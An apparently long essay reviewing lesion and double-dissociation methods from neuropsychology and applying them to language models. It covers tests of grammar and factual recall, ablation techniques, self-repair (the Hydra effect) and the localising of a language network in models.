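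Plaut's network had no module for either concrete or abstract words, but it did have two parts with different jobs. For this reason Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, regards the disagreement as mainly about the word "module". That seems fair, but the opposite deficits still reflected a real division inside the network that the test labels misdescribed. A language model that lost grammar after one lesion and facts after another might similarly be divided between, for example, using the recent text and recalling common phrases.

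Malharin and colleagues repeated Plaut's experiment in a simpler network with only two sets of units, one for letters and one for meanings. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage it hurt concrete words more in some copies. Damage to the connections among the meaning units hurt concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases. The first result is weaker than it sounds because they counted any copy with a larger error on one kind of word, without testing whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. They also compared the two kinds of word within each copy, and a single resource can produce the same pattern in that comparison.

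### Small networks and lucky lesions

Bullinaria and Chater had argued in 1995 that some early networks showed opposite deficits of a different sort because the networks were too small. As Bullinaria recounts, they trained networks on a mixture of regular items, which all followed one rule, and irregular items, which had to be learned one by one. In a small network, a single unit may contribute so much to an answer that it acts as a module. Removing it can ruin performance on almost any group of items, regular or irregular. When they made the networks larger and spread the work over more units, only single dissociations remained, and the regular items always survived better.

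Bullinaria later measured the cause directly. In a network with 30 units in its middle layer, many individual contributions to an output were larger than the total because others offset them, but few were in a network with 100 units. He estimated that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units before such accidents disappear.

He also found an exception in a large network. When irregular items occurred in training about 30 times as often as regular ones, the advantage of being common roughly balanced the advantage of following a rule. Removing whole units upset this balance at a different rate from removing single connections, and certain amounts of damage produced a full crossover. He had to choose the settings carefully to get this result, but real language has a similar balance, since irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often. The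 same caution applies to tests of language models, because nearly every English sentence gives a model practice in grammar, while a given fact may appear in only a handful of documents. A test of grammar against facts is therefore also a test of common against rare material unless the researchers match the two for frequency.

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found another way that chance can produce what looks like structure. Their network learned to form English plurals and past tenses, using one route for both regular and irregular words. They then made 1,065 lesions, each removing a random 3% of the connections. Although the lesions were equally severe, their effects varied widely, and the scores formed a skewed bell curve. At the extremes, some lesions ruined regular verbs and spared irregular nouns, and others did the opposite. A researcher who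 saw only one lesion from each extreme would have found a textbook double dissociation. Patients described in journals may be similar extremes, since doctors seldom write up ordinary cases.

The experiment's setup made extreme results more likely. Juola and Plunkett lesioned the network at the stage of training where it performed worst, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. The network also got only 20 irregular nouns right before any damage, so a single noun could change that score by five percentage points.

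In a 2006 follow-up, which Davies summarises, Plunkett and Bandelow tested 13,720 random lesions in a better-trained network. They used a strict definition, counting an ability as intact at 95% or more of its original level and as impaired at 50% or less. 126 lesions spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, and one lesion did the reverse. Davies calculates that two lesions picked at random would form a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for a double dissociation between two patients whom nobody selected, though it can easily explain one found by picking the best pair out of thousands.

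### Reversed association

All of this leaves the proof about a single resource untouched, but the proof assumes that more of the resource never hurts. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, built a network for which this is false. It computes each number in a sequence from the two before it,

$$x_{n+1} = \lambda\, x_n (1 - x_{n-1}),$$

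and draws a figure by plotting each number against the next. If $\lambda$ is below 2, the figure is a spiral, and if $\lambda$ is above 2, it is a loop. The network draws spirals with $\lambda$ at 1.95 and loops with $\lambda$ at 2.05. Damage that removes mostly excitatory connections might lower the effective value by 5%, so that the setting for loops now produces a spiral. Damage that removes mostly inhibitory connections can raise the value and turn spirals into loops. No unit is special, and one number controls both tasks, but a high value helps with one and harms the other.

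John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter criterion in 1988, called reversed association, that deals with such trade-offs. It requires one pair of conditions in which both scores rise together, and another pair in which one score rises while the other falls. If a single process drives both scores, and each score changes with it in only one direction, the scores must either always move together or always move apart, so a reversed association rules out such a process. Moderate damage to Ganis and Chater's network can make it fail on loops or on spirals but never on both at once, so it produces a double dissociation without a reversed association.

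Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, worked out what a dissociation proves under different assumptions. If more of the process always improves both scores, an ordinary crossover is enough to reject a single process, as in the proof above. They also corrected Dunn and Kirsner's belief that a reversed association shows two processes to be independent. Suppose that one score rises with $p_1 + p_2$, and that $p_2$ always equals $-p_1^2$. The second process is completely determined by the first, yet the score rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the other score always rises with $p_1$, the two scores rise together at first and then move in opposite directions, which is a reversed association.

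In a language model, the stricter criterion adds less than one might hope. Removing most of the network ruins both grammar and factual recall, so it is easy to find a pair of conditions between which both scores move together. Any crossover then completes the reversed association. This shows that damage to the model varies in at least two ways, but one of them may simply be how much of the model is left.

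### Evidence instead of proof

Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was "what is needed for conclusive proof". Davies rejects that standard and denies that neuropsychologists ever really relied on it. No evidence in science logically guarantees the theory that explains it, so critics who show that a double dissociation can arise without modules show only that it is like other evidence. On his account, researchers list the explanations they can think of and ask which best fits everything they know. Simulations such as Plaut's matter because they add possible explanations to that list.

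Bayes' theorem gives the weight of the evidence $D$ for a theory of two systems, $T_2$, over a theory of one, $T_1$:

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}.$$

Davies uses invented figures for a brain with two regions to illustrate how strongly a double dissociation supports separate systems. If one system does both tasks, two patients form a double dissociation one time in a thousand. If there are two systems, there is an even chance that each is spread over the whole brain, and the figure is then also one in a thousand. Otherwise each system has its own region, and the patients form a double dissociation one time in ten if their lesions are in different regions, and never if they are in the same one. Without knowing where the lesions are, a double dissociation is 25.5 times as likely under two systems as under one. If scans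 show that the lesions are in different regions, the ratio rises to 50.5. Even with the scans, someone who started out 100 to 1 against separate systems should still be about 2 to 1 against.

Knowing the location helps only if the systems are in the same places in both patients. If they were just as likely to have swapped places, the ratio would drop back to 25.5. Researchers on language models can avoid this problem by making both lesions in copies of the same model. But to say how strongly a crossover favours separate systems, they also need to know how often the same lesions would produce a crossover in a model with shared systems and in a model with separate ones. Davies's figure of 1.3 in a million comes from random lesions of a known single-route network, and he notes that someone would have to lesion a two-route network in the same way to get a matching figure.

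### A checklist for language models

Each patient has one lesion, often large and poorly located for study, and the brain may have reorganised before testing. With a model, researchers can make an exact copy, test it, damage a known part, and then start again from the original. Juola and Plunkett pointed out in 1998 that researchers can lesion a network many times and use averages instead of relying on striking cases.

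Researchers can choose which parts of a language model to lesion, but they can't choose where a patient has a stroke. Shallice argued that a double dissociation in a network should count only if no complicated procedure had picked the neurons in order to produce it. Strokes meet this condition. A computer search through billions of parameters for those that affect facts but spare grammar does not, and it might separate almost any two lists of words.

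Hidden back-up strategies are hard to detect in both models and patients. Chater imagines someone who injures their right hand and can still pick fruit with the left, but can no longer write on a blackboard. Someone else injures their legs and can still write sitting down, but can't reach the fruit. Before their injuries, both people used their right hand and legs for both tasks. Likewise, a model that can still name capitals after a lesion may have used the lesioned part to name them before.

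The following checks address the alternatives to separate systems for grammar and facts.

1. Compare the lesions on each test separately. Grammar should be better after lesion A than after lesion B, and factual recall better after B than after A, by more than the scores vary on repeated sets of questions.
2. Vary the size of each lesion up to complete removal. A grammar score that stays at 100% may hide a loss of spare capacity, and complete removal can expose a part that both abilities need.
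3. Make many random lesions of the same size and report all the results. They also show how closely the two scores normally go together. As Bates and colleagues point out, a modest gap between two scores that nearly always agree can be more unusual than a pair of extreme scores.
4. Pick the lesion with one set of questions and score it with another. An advantage that came from luck with particular words should shrink on the new set.
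5. Run the same search on an arbitrary division, such as countries from the first and second halves of the alphabet. If it finds an equally clean double dissociation there, the one between grammar and facts means little.
6. Match the tests for difficulty and for how often the model met such material in training.
7. Try the lesions on a model whose facts and grammar are known to be separate and on one where they are known to be shared, if such models exist. The difference between the results is the best measure of what a crossover is worth.
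8. Repeat the experiment on models trained from different random starting points. The lesioned units will differ from model to model, but a division that training reliably produces should turn up again.

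## Choosing tests of fluency and of knowledge

Even a well-made lesion can give a misleading result if one test is easier than the other or draws on both abilities, so researchers need to check the tests on the intact model first.

### Measures of fluency

Most studies of grammar in language models use minimal pairs, such as "The keys on the cabinet are rusty" and "The keys on the cabinet is rusty". The two sentences differ in one small respect, and only one is grammatical. An experimenter computes the probability the model gives each sentence and scores the item as correct if the grammatical one is more probable. Guessing gives a score of 50%. The model doesn't have to follow an instruction, so the test works even on very small or badly damaged models. BLiMP, the benchmark that OLMo 2 passed early in its training, consists of such pairs.

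A model might prefer "keys are" just because those words often occur together in its training text. Testing plurals of invented words avoids this problem, because a model that continues "one trult, two" with "trults" cannot be repeating a phrase from that text. But these tests cover only a small part of grammar, and a model that splits words into pieces may only have to add an "s".

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

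$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the actual next token a geometric mean probability of one in ten. Researchers often use perplexity to check that a lesion has left a model's language intact, but it counts every token, including those that depend on facts. If a lesion cuts the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.009 in a 100-token passage and changes nothing else, the model has lost the fact, but its perplexity rises by less than 5%. Perplexity is therefore a poor way to identify the kind of damage, though it can detect gross damage well.

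None of these measures requires the model to write more than a word or two, but fluency means producing well-formed text. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) measured fluency more directly by rating the acceptability of text that a model generated at successive points in its training. The ratings jumped between 5 and 13 billion training tokens, when the samples also began to read as well-formed prose. Scores on school mathematics, world knowledge and common sense showed no matching jump. Lesion studies need a measure like this too, because a damaged model might still choose correctly between "is" and "are" even if it writes the same phrase over and over.

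### Factual questions and the language they need

In closed-book recall, a model answers factual questions with no document or search tool. To name the capital of France, it has to understand the question, retrieve the fact and write the answer in a form the grader accepts. A lesion that affects only the first or last of these steps will lower the factual score even though the model still has the fact.

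Bad grammar in the prompt can be enough to lower a model's score, as Semenov and Sennrich (2025) found in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*. The benchmark they examined, MLAMA, inserts names into fixed templates and so produces many ungrammatical sentences. For example, its Russian template for "was born" has a masculine verb, which is wrong for a woman such as the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. They replaced the templates with whole sentences from Google Translate and had Llama-2-7B rank each correct answer against up to 50 wrong ones. The share of facts for which the correct answer ranked first rose from 57.9% to 67.0% in Czech and from 51.2% to 58.6% in Russian. It rose less in Ukrainian and did not rise in Croatian.

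The model was the same, so the gains came entirely from the wording. Grammar may not explain all of them, because ChatGPT's translations, which had to use prescribed names, helped less and lowered the Croatian score. Still, a lesion that only made the model worse at Czech could be mistaken for one that removed facts.

One control is to put the fact in the prompt and ask the same question. If the prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and a lesioned model still cannot name the capital, the model has trouble understanding the question or producing the answer, whether or not it has also lost the fact. Success is less informative because the model could copy the only city in the prompt.

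Items that test word meaning can distort tests of both fluency and knowledge. Patients with semantic dementia lose words along with concepts, so a grammar test containing "Roses are a type of" would exaggerate the damage to their grammar. In a test of facts, the same item might measure a purely verbal association. Scoring word meaning separately seems safest.

### Matching difficulty before a lesion

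Average BLiMP scores vary little between models. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) lists 80% for a model with 135 million parameters and 84% for Llama 3 with 70 billion. These averages combine rules that models have mastered with rules on which they do no better than guessing. Llama 3 scored only 49.6% on a set of pairs that test reflexive pronouns in reordered sentences.

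Rules that a model handles very well or very badly cause problems for lesion studies. If the model prefers the correct sentence by a wide margin, its score may not change until the damage is severe. If it scores below 50%, it systematically prefers the wrong sentence, so a lesion that reduced it to random guessing would *raise* its score. GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, scored 20.9% on pairs that test where "only" has to appear for "ever" to be allowed. Researchers have to remove such items before the experiment starts.

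A useful measure of how much a model has to spare is the margin between the right and wrong answers,

$$m = \ln\frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose the margin is 6 for "are" over "is" on a grammar item and 2 for "Paris" over "Lyon" on a factual item. A lesion that subtracts 3 from every margin leaves the grammar item correct but makes "Lyon" more likely than "Paris". Accuracy drops only on the factual item, although the lesion lowered both margins equally.

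To prevent this, researchers can put both kinds of item in the same two-choice format, drop those that the intact model gets wrong, and pair each remaining grammar item with a fact that has a similar margin. Using the same format also makes chance performance equal. Otherwise, 80% on minimal pairs, where guessing gives 50%, is hard to compare with 74% on open questions, where guessing gives almost 0%. Researchers can then run the matched sets on a smaller model from the same family or on an earlier stage of training. If accuracy drops much sooner on the facts than on the grammar items, the facts are probably still the more fragile set. After matching, the remaining facts will be unusually well known and the remaining grammar items unusually hard, so the result may not apply to typical items.

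Matching items by how often the training text illustrates them is harder, because sentences that illustrate a rule are difficult to count. Renduchintala and Bhatia avoided this problem by adding their own examples. They trained GPT-2 Small on 100 million tokens and replaced 1% of the text with passages containing about 3,000 examples of one rule. Scores improved on eight of the nine rules on which the model had done worst. The score for "only" and "ever" rose from 20.9% to 69.4%, while unrelated synthetic text did not help. For the reflexive pronouns, about 30 examples raised the score from 37.2% to 72.3%, far above that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Researchers could use the same method to match facts to grammar by inserting an invented fact as many times as a rare construction and comparing how well the model retains each after a lesion.

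### Model size and linguistic competence

*Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) proposes small models that handle language and look up facts elsewhere. Its main evidence is that grammar and factual knowledge grow differently with model size, based on tests of 23 models from seven families, ranging from 135 million to 32 billion parameters. The linguistic score averages tests of vocabulary, grammar and sentence meaning. A second score measures recall of facts, and a third measures how well the model answers questions about a text it can read.

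All three scores rose with model size, and the score for recalled facts rose fastest. On a logarithmic scale of size, the slope was 0.059 for recalled facts and 0.029 for the linguistic score. Size explained 81% of the variation in recalled facts and about half of the variation in the linguistic score. Collado-Montañez and colleagues conclude that linguistic competence levels off at moderate size, with diminishing returns beyond 5 to 7 billion parameters. Their significance tests are less decisive, since the increase from medium to large models was not significant for any of the three scores.

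The individual tests are more informative than the averages. The table shows the smallest model in the study and the four sizes of OLMo 2.

| Model | Grammar (BLiMP) | Same word, same meaning? | Sentence meaning | Recalled facts (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135M | 79% | 50% | 41% | 5% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 82% | 54% | 59% | 38% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 82% | 52% | 72% | 63% |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 81% | 57% | 75% | 67% |
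| OLMo 2, 32B | 81% | 57% | 74% | 74% |

The smallest model scored within a few points of the largest on grammar, so grammar scores did not rise and then level off at moderate size. Most models did little better than chance on the vocabulary test, in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Most of the growth in the linguistic score therefore came from tests of sentence meaning, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. These tests require inference and often some knowledge of the world, so they are a doubtful measure of linguistic form.

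The score for recalled facts is also a mixture. Besides TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Part of TruthfulQA compares the wording of a model's answers with reference answers, and on that part Qwen2.5 scored 36% with 3 billion parameters but 12% with 32 billion. Even on TriviaQA, larger models don't always score higher. Falcon3 with 10 billion parameters scored 19%, while a Gemma 2 model a quarter of its size scored 51%. Training data or the format of Falcon3's answers could explain this. The contrast within the OLMo 2 family has fewer confounds, and it supports the claim that a small model can do as well on grammar, at least as BLiMP measures it, as one many times larger.

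### One mechanism with two growth curves

A single mechanism can produce both curves if it is trained on far more examples of grammar than of facts, so the curves don't show that a model stores grammar and facts in different parts, one of which fills up early.

*Predictable Confabulations*, by Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), describes a mechanism of this kind. It starts from the overlapping codes of superposition. When the model retrieves one fact, it also picks up interference from the others. In a space of $N$ dimensions, two unrelated codes typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a larger model has less interference. More frequent appearances in the training text give a fact a stronger signal, and the model recalls the fact if the signal exceeds the interference. This suggests the formula

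$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $S$ measures how common the topic is.

To test the formula, Smith and colleagues had models list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They estimated how common a topic was from the number of scholarly works on it. The formula explained 60% of the variation across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and 74% to 94% within single model families. They note that the data are consistent with this account but don't rule out others.

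We can see what the formula would imply for grammar by setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 and $\gamma$ to −12, and letting $S$ be the number of times the training text uses a grammar rule or states a fact. As an example, we compare a rule used a million times with a fact stated a thousand times.

| Parameters | Grammar rule | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 88% | 27% |
| 10 billion | 98% | 73% |

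The rule gains 10 percentage points and the fact gains 46, although the same formula produces both gains. Different growth rates therefore do not require separate parts. These numbers are invented, and real grammar doesn't always follow such a curve. For example, Llama 3 did no better on the reflexive pronouns with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates that models store between 2 and 3.6 bits of information per parameter, and that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters. There are far fewer grammatical rules than facts, and each rule applies to an unlimited number of sentences. A model that stored grammar and facts together would therefore run out of new grammar to learn long before it ran out of new facts.

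The gap remains when items are matched for difficulty. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested six sizes of the Pythia model. The largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on BLiMP and 75.7% on a mixture of functional tasks. Grammar scores also levelled off first, and both results held when the items were matched for difficulty and length. However, the functional tasks tested physical common sense, keeping track of situations and spotting absurdities rather than recall of facts. Items of equal difficulty can also differ greatly in how often similar items appeared in a model's training data.

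### Encoded facts and known facts

A model that answers a factual question wrongly may lack the fact or may have failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark that distinguishes the two. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and used web searches to discard any with more than one possible answer.

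One fact is that bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another group. Two tasks measure whether a model has encoded this fact. In one, the model reads the Wikipedia passage up to "along with bassist" and completes it. In the other, it reads the same passage and then a question about the bassist's name. Four more questions, without the passage, measure whether the model knows the fact. Two are direct questions whose answer is Paterson, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday wording. The other two are reversed, so the answer is the band. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

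Each model answered every question eight times. If $c$ of the answers to question $q$ were correct and $i$ were incorrect, the question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}.$$

A model *encodes* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks, and *knows* it if its grade is above 0.5 on all four questions without the passage. The passage tasks never allow thinking (intermediate reasoning before the answer), because a model might use it to work out a fact it had not stored. The researchers measured knowledge both with and without thinking. Both definitions concern only behaviour, so they would miss a fact that showed up only in a model's internal states.

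The results cover 13 models from Google and OpenAI, all older than today's best. The table gives a selection, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98 | 72 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 95 | 62 | 22 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92 | 57 | 18 | 18 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 76 | 36 | 9 | 32 |
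| Gemma 3, 1B | 14 | 1 | 1 | 13 |

Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without thinking, though GPT-5.2 falls slightly outside both ranges. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not know directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. The group concludes that for the strongest models, the main obstacle is now recalling facts rather than storing them.

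Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 84.6% from the most visited pages and 63.3% from the least visited. Reversed questions were also harder for nearly every model, but when the answers were multiple-choice, most models did at least as well on them as on direct questions. For example, a model that could not name the band Love and Money might still pick it from a list of four.

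### Either of two tasks, all four questions

The two definitions set very different standards. Suppose a model passes every task with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the passage makes no difference. Then the shares of encoded and known facts are

$$P(\text{encoded}) = 1-(1-p)^2, \qquad P(\text{known}) = p^4.$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the model encodes 99% of facts and knows 66%. These figures are close to the published ones, even though this imaginary model recalls facts equally well with and without the passage. Real answers about the same fact will not be fully independent. If the model always passed or failed all six tasks together, both shares would be 90%. To interpret the published gap, we need to know how close real models are to each extreme.

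GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%. If success in one direction were independent of success in the other, it would pass all four for 61%. The actual figure is about 65%, so success in one direction only weakly predicts success in the other. GPT-5 failed at least one direct question for 17% of the encoded facts, and adding the reversed questions doubled the failures to 35%. Both passage tasks run in the direct direction, so about half of the gap concerns a direction in which nobody had measured encoding. Even the 17% comes from comparing success on either of two passage tasks with success on both of two questions. If GPT-5 had an independent chance of $p = 0.9$ of passing each task and question, that comparison would produce a gap of 18 points even if the passage didn't help.

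Several of the paper's checks bear on this, though none uses an equal number of tasks on each side. With passing grades as high as 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures became more prominent. But a stricter threshold amounts to a lower $p$, and lowering $p$ from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces encoded facts only from 99% to 96% while known facts fall from 66% to 41%. For wording, 104 statistical tests showed no significant difference between phrasings close to Wikipedia's and everyday ones. The two phrasings are therefore about equally hard, but a model could still fail them on different facts. Resampling the eight answers changed each task's overall pass rate by at most about half a point, but individual facts near the threshold could still have fallen on the wrong side of it.

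The same arithmetic weakens the conclusion about rare facts. The imaginary model would encode 99.5% of popular facts with a $p$ of about 0.93, and 94.5% of rare ones with a $p$ of about 0.77. At those values, it would know 75% of the popular facts and 34% of the rare ones. The definitions would therefore produce a small gap in encoding and a large gap in recall anyway.

The central claim still has good support, because models do produce some facts with the passage that they don't produce without it. Lucky guesses cannot explain why encoding stayed high under the strict threshold, which requires a model to answer correctly essentially every time. The passage doesn't usually give the answer away either, since the smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, although a stronger model might guess better. Thinking also made the models trained for it more consistent, whereas simply varying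 their answers would have made them less consistent. The size of the recall problem remains uncertain. A fairer estimate would compare, for each fact, a model's answers to the same question with and without the passage.

The finding that thinking helps mainly with encoded facts is weaker evidence for separate storage and retrieval systems than it first appears, because differences in the strength of facts and the difficulty of questions could also explain it. Suppose each fact has a single strength, and the passage lowers the strength needed for a right answer. Facts of middling strength would then count as encoded but not known, and a little extra help from thinking would be enough for the model to recall many of them. The model would get very weak facts wrong with or without the passage.

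### Comparison with the clinical signs

Like patients with an access failure, the language models benefit from cues, such as the passage or a list of possible answers. Patients with semantic dementia gain little from cues. According to *Semantic dementia*, even a choice of three words does not help them, though it may help a person with Alzheimer's disease.

The inconsistency of GPT-5's failures also suggests a problem of access. Its failures on direct and reversed questions were close to independent, which is more like the variable failures of semantic aphasia than the consistent ones of semantic dementia. Assuming independence inflates the gap between encoded and known facts, but by clinical standards independent failures are also a sign that the knowledge is present but not reliably accessible. However, a model might store "Paterson formed Love and Money" in a form that leads only from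 the band to the bassist, in which case failing the reversed question would be a storage failure for the other direction. The multiple-choice results count against this explanation, though recognising a link may require less than producing it.

The effect of frequency suggests the opposite, since a deficit that spares familiar knowledge is supposed to indicate lost storage. The language models did worse on rare facts, but they recalled many of them when given a cue. Rapp and Caramazza (1993) argued in *On the distinction between deficits of access and deficits of storage* that all such criteria depend on a theory of how the system works. According to Smith and colleagues, a rare fact has a weak signal among many competitors, so a model can store it in its weights and still fail to retrieve it when asked an ordinary question.

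*Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia* distinguishes two problems with access. One is trouble getting from a particular kind of input, such as spoken words, to its meaning, and the other is trouble controlling what comes to mind. Failures on reversed questions look more like the first, since the model can recognise the answer but doesn't produce it from the question. A lesion study can check for this by giving the damaged model the passage as well as the question. If the model then answers "Paris" again, the lesion has not erased the fact.

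## Damaging a model and ruling out artefacts

If a lesioned model can no longer name the capital of France, the lesion may have removed that fact or disrupted the model so badly that it can no longer name anything. If the model still answers "Paris", the lesioned part may have been irrelevant, or another part may have compensated for its loss. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to consider both where and how they made the lesion.

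### What replaces the missing part

Researchers can lesion a model by changing its weights, which stay the same for every input, or its activations, the values it computes from a particular input. A lesion to an activation has to replace it with some number, because the next layer needs an input. Suppose a unit's activation is 21 when the sentence's subject is plural and 19 when it is singular. The table shows how each common kind of lesion changes that activation.

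| Lesion | Activation at the end of "The keys on the cabinet" |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Zeroing | 0 |
| Replacing it with its mean | 20 |
| Swapping in the value from "The key on the cabinet" | 19 |
| Adding noise | 21 plus a random number |

Zeroing removes the information about number, but it also removes the large constant value that the unit had for every input. During training, later layers received only values near 20 from this unit, so training did not determine how they would respond to 0. Hanna and colleagues call such a state out of distribution. A drop in performance after zeroing may mean that the unit carried useful information, or only that the model failed because it was out of distribution. Zeroing weights can also put the model in such a state.

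Replacing an activation with its mean is usually less disruptive, but the mean can also be a value that never occurs. For example, suppose two units have activations of 1 and −1 for plural subjects and −1 and 1 for singular ones. Both have a mean of 0, so replacing them produces a pair of zeros that never occurred in training. Adding noise has a similar problem, because a small amount leaves the information readable and a large amount pushes the model out of distribution.

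Swapping largely avoids this because the new values come from a real input, although the mixture of old and new values may still be unusual. But a swap removes only what differs between the two inputs. If researchers swap activations from a prompt about Italy into one about France, they can find the parts that encode which country the prompt is about. A part that makes the model name a city at all would behave the same for both prompts, so the swap would leave it intact. Hanna and colleagues knew of no equivalent method for weights.

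Han and colleagues accepted the criticism of zeroing and used swaps for their main experiment, but they also compared three methods on one model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They found the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that mattered most for one language task, disabled them and tested the model on other tasks.

| Method | Accuracy lost on other language tasks | Accuracy lost on reasoning tasks |
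|---|---|---|
| Swapping | 19.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Mean | 6.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Zeroing | 8.5 points | 0.7 points |

Swaps did the most damage to language, as Han and colleagues expected, because they supply wrong information instead of just removing the right information. They also look the most selective, but the method may explain part of that. One arithmetic item pairs "132 - 129 =" with "130 - 129 =". A neuron that processes the format of the problem has much the same activation for both, so swapping hardly affects it even if the model needs it. Zeroing and mean replacement do not have this limitation, and they also left reasoning almost intact. The selectivity therefore seems real, though a ratio of 10 or 12 to 1 is probably a better estimate of its size than the 49 to 1 from swapping.

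### Self-repair

The harm from a lesion can also be smaller than the damaged part's normal contribution. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct contribution is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's highest-scoring next token. The total effect is how much that token's score changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

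The total effect should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because damage to one layer can also disrupt the layers after it. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to changes in later layers. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the same answer than it had in the intact model. Most other attention layers hardly changed. Late feed-forward layers normally lowered the preferred token's score, but many lowered it less after the damage. The group called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

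The loss that an experimenter sees is therefore

$$\text{loss} = d - r_{\text{attention}} - r_{\text{feed-forward}},$$

where $d$ is the direct contribution of the lesioned layer and the other two terms are the compensation from later layers. If the layer contributed 4 points, a later attention layer adds 2 and the feed-forward layers suppress the answer by 1 point less, the score drops by only 1. An experimenter who looked only at the final score would conclude that the layer was a quarter as important as it really was.

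This model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and would encourage a model to develop back-ups. Part of the compensation could come from rescaling, because a transformer scales the residual stream to a standard size before it computes the final scores. Suppose the stream is the sum of two perpendicular vectors with lengths 3 and 4. Its total length is 5, so scaling it to 1 shrinks the two parts to 0.6 and 0.8. If a lesion removes the first vector, the second grows from 0.8 to 1, although the output of the layer that wrote it has not changed. Rescaling cannot explain all of the compensation, because it would strengthen the contributions of all the remaining layers, not just layer 20. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) continued this research.

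Self-repair is a particular problem when comparing grammar with facts. If a model has more back-up for facts than for grammar, lesioning parts that both abilities use would appear to spare the facts. To detect back-up, researchers can measure each layer's direct contribution as well as its total effect, and lesion layers 18 and 20 together to see whether the answer disappears.

### A language network in language models

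AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the localiser that neuroscientists use to find the human language network. They gave 18 models 240 sentences of twelve words each and 240 lists of twelve non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They counted each number in the stream after each layer as a separate unit, so Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. For each unit they compared the average size of its activation for sentences, $\bar{x}_S$, with the average for non-words, $\bar{x}_N$, using the statistic

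$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240 + s_N^2/240}},$$

where $s_S$ and $s_N$ measure how much the activation varies within each condition. The 1% of units with the highest $t$ became the model's "language network".

They then lesioned these units in ten of the 18 models and compared the effects with those of lesioning the same number of random units, averaged over three random draws. BLiMP and SyntaxGym test grammar, and GLUE tests broader understanding, such as recognising the sentiment of a sentence. The table gives average accuracy across the ten models, calculated from the group's per-model results.

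| Test | Intact | 0.125% language units removed | 0.125% random | 1% language units removed | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 82.7% | 71.7% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 80.8% |
| SyntaxGym | 80.8% | 62.8% | 80.4% | 34.4% | 78.0% |
| GLUE | 56.5% | 48.5% | 56.2% | 41.3% | 54.0% |

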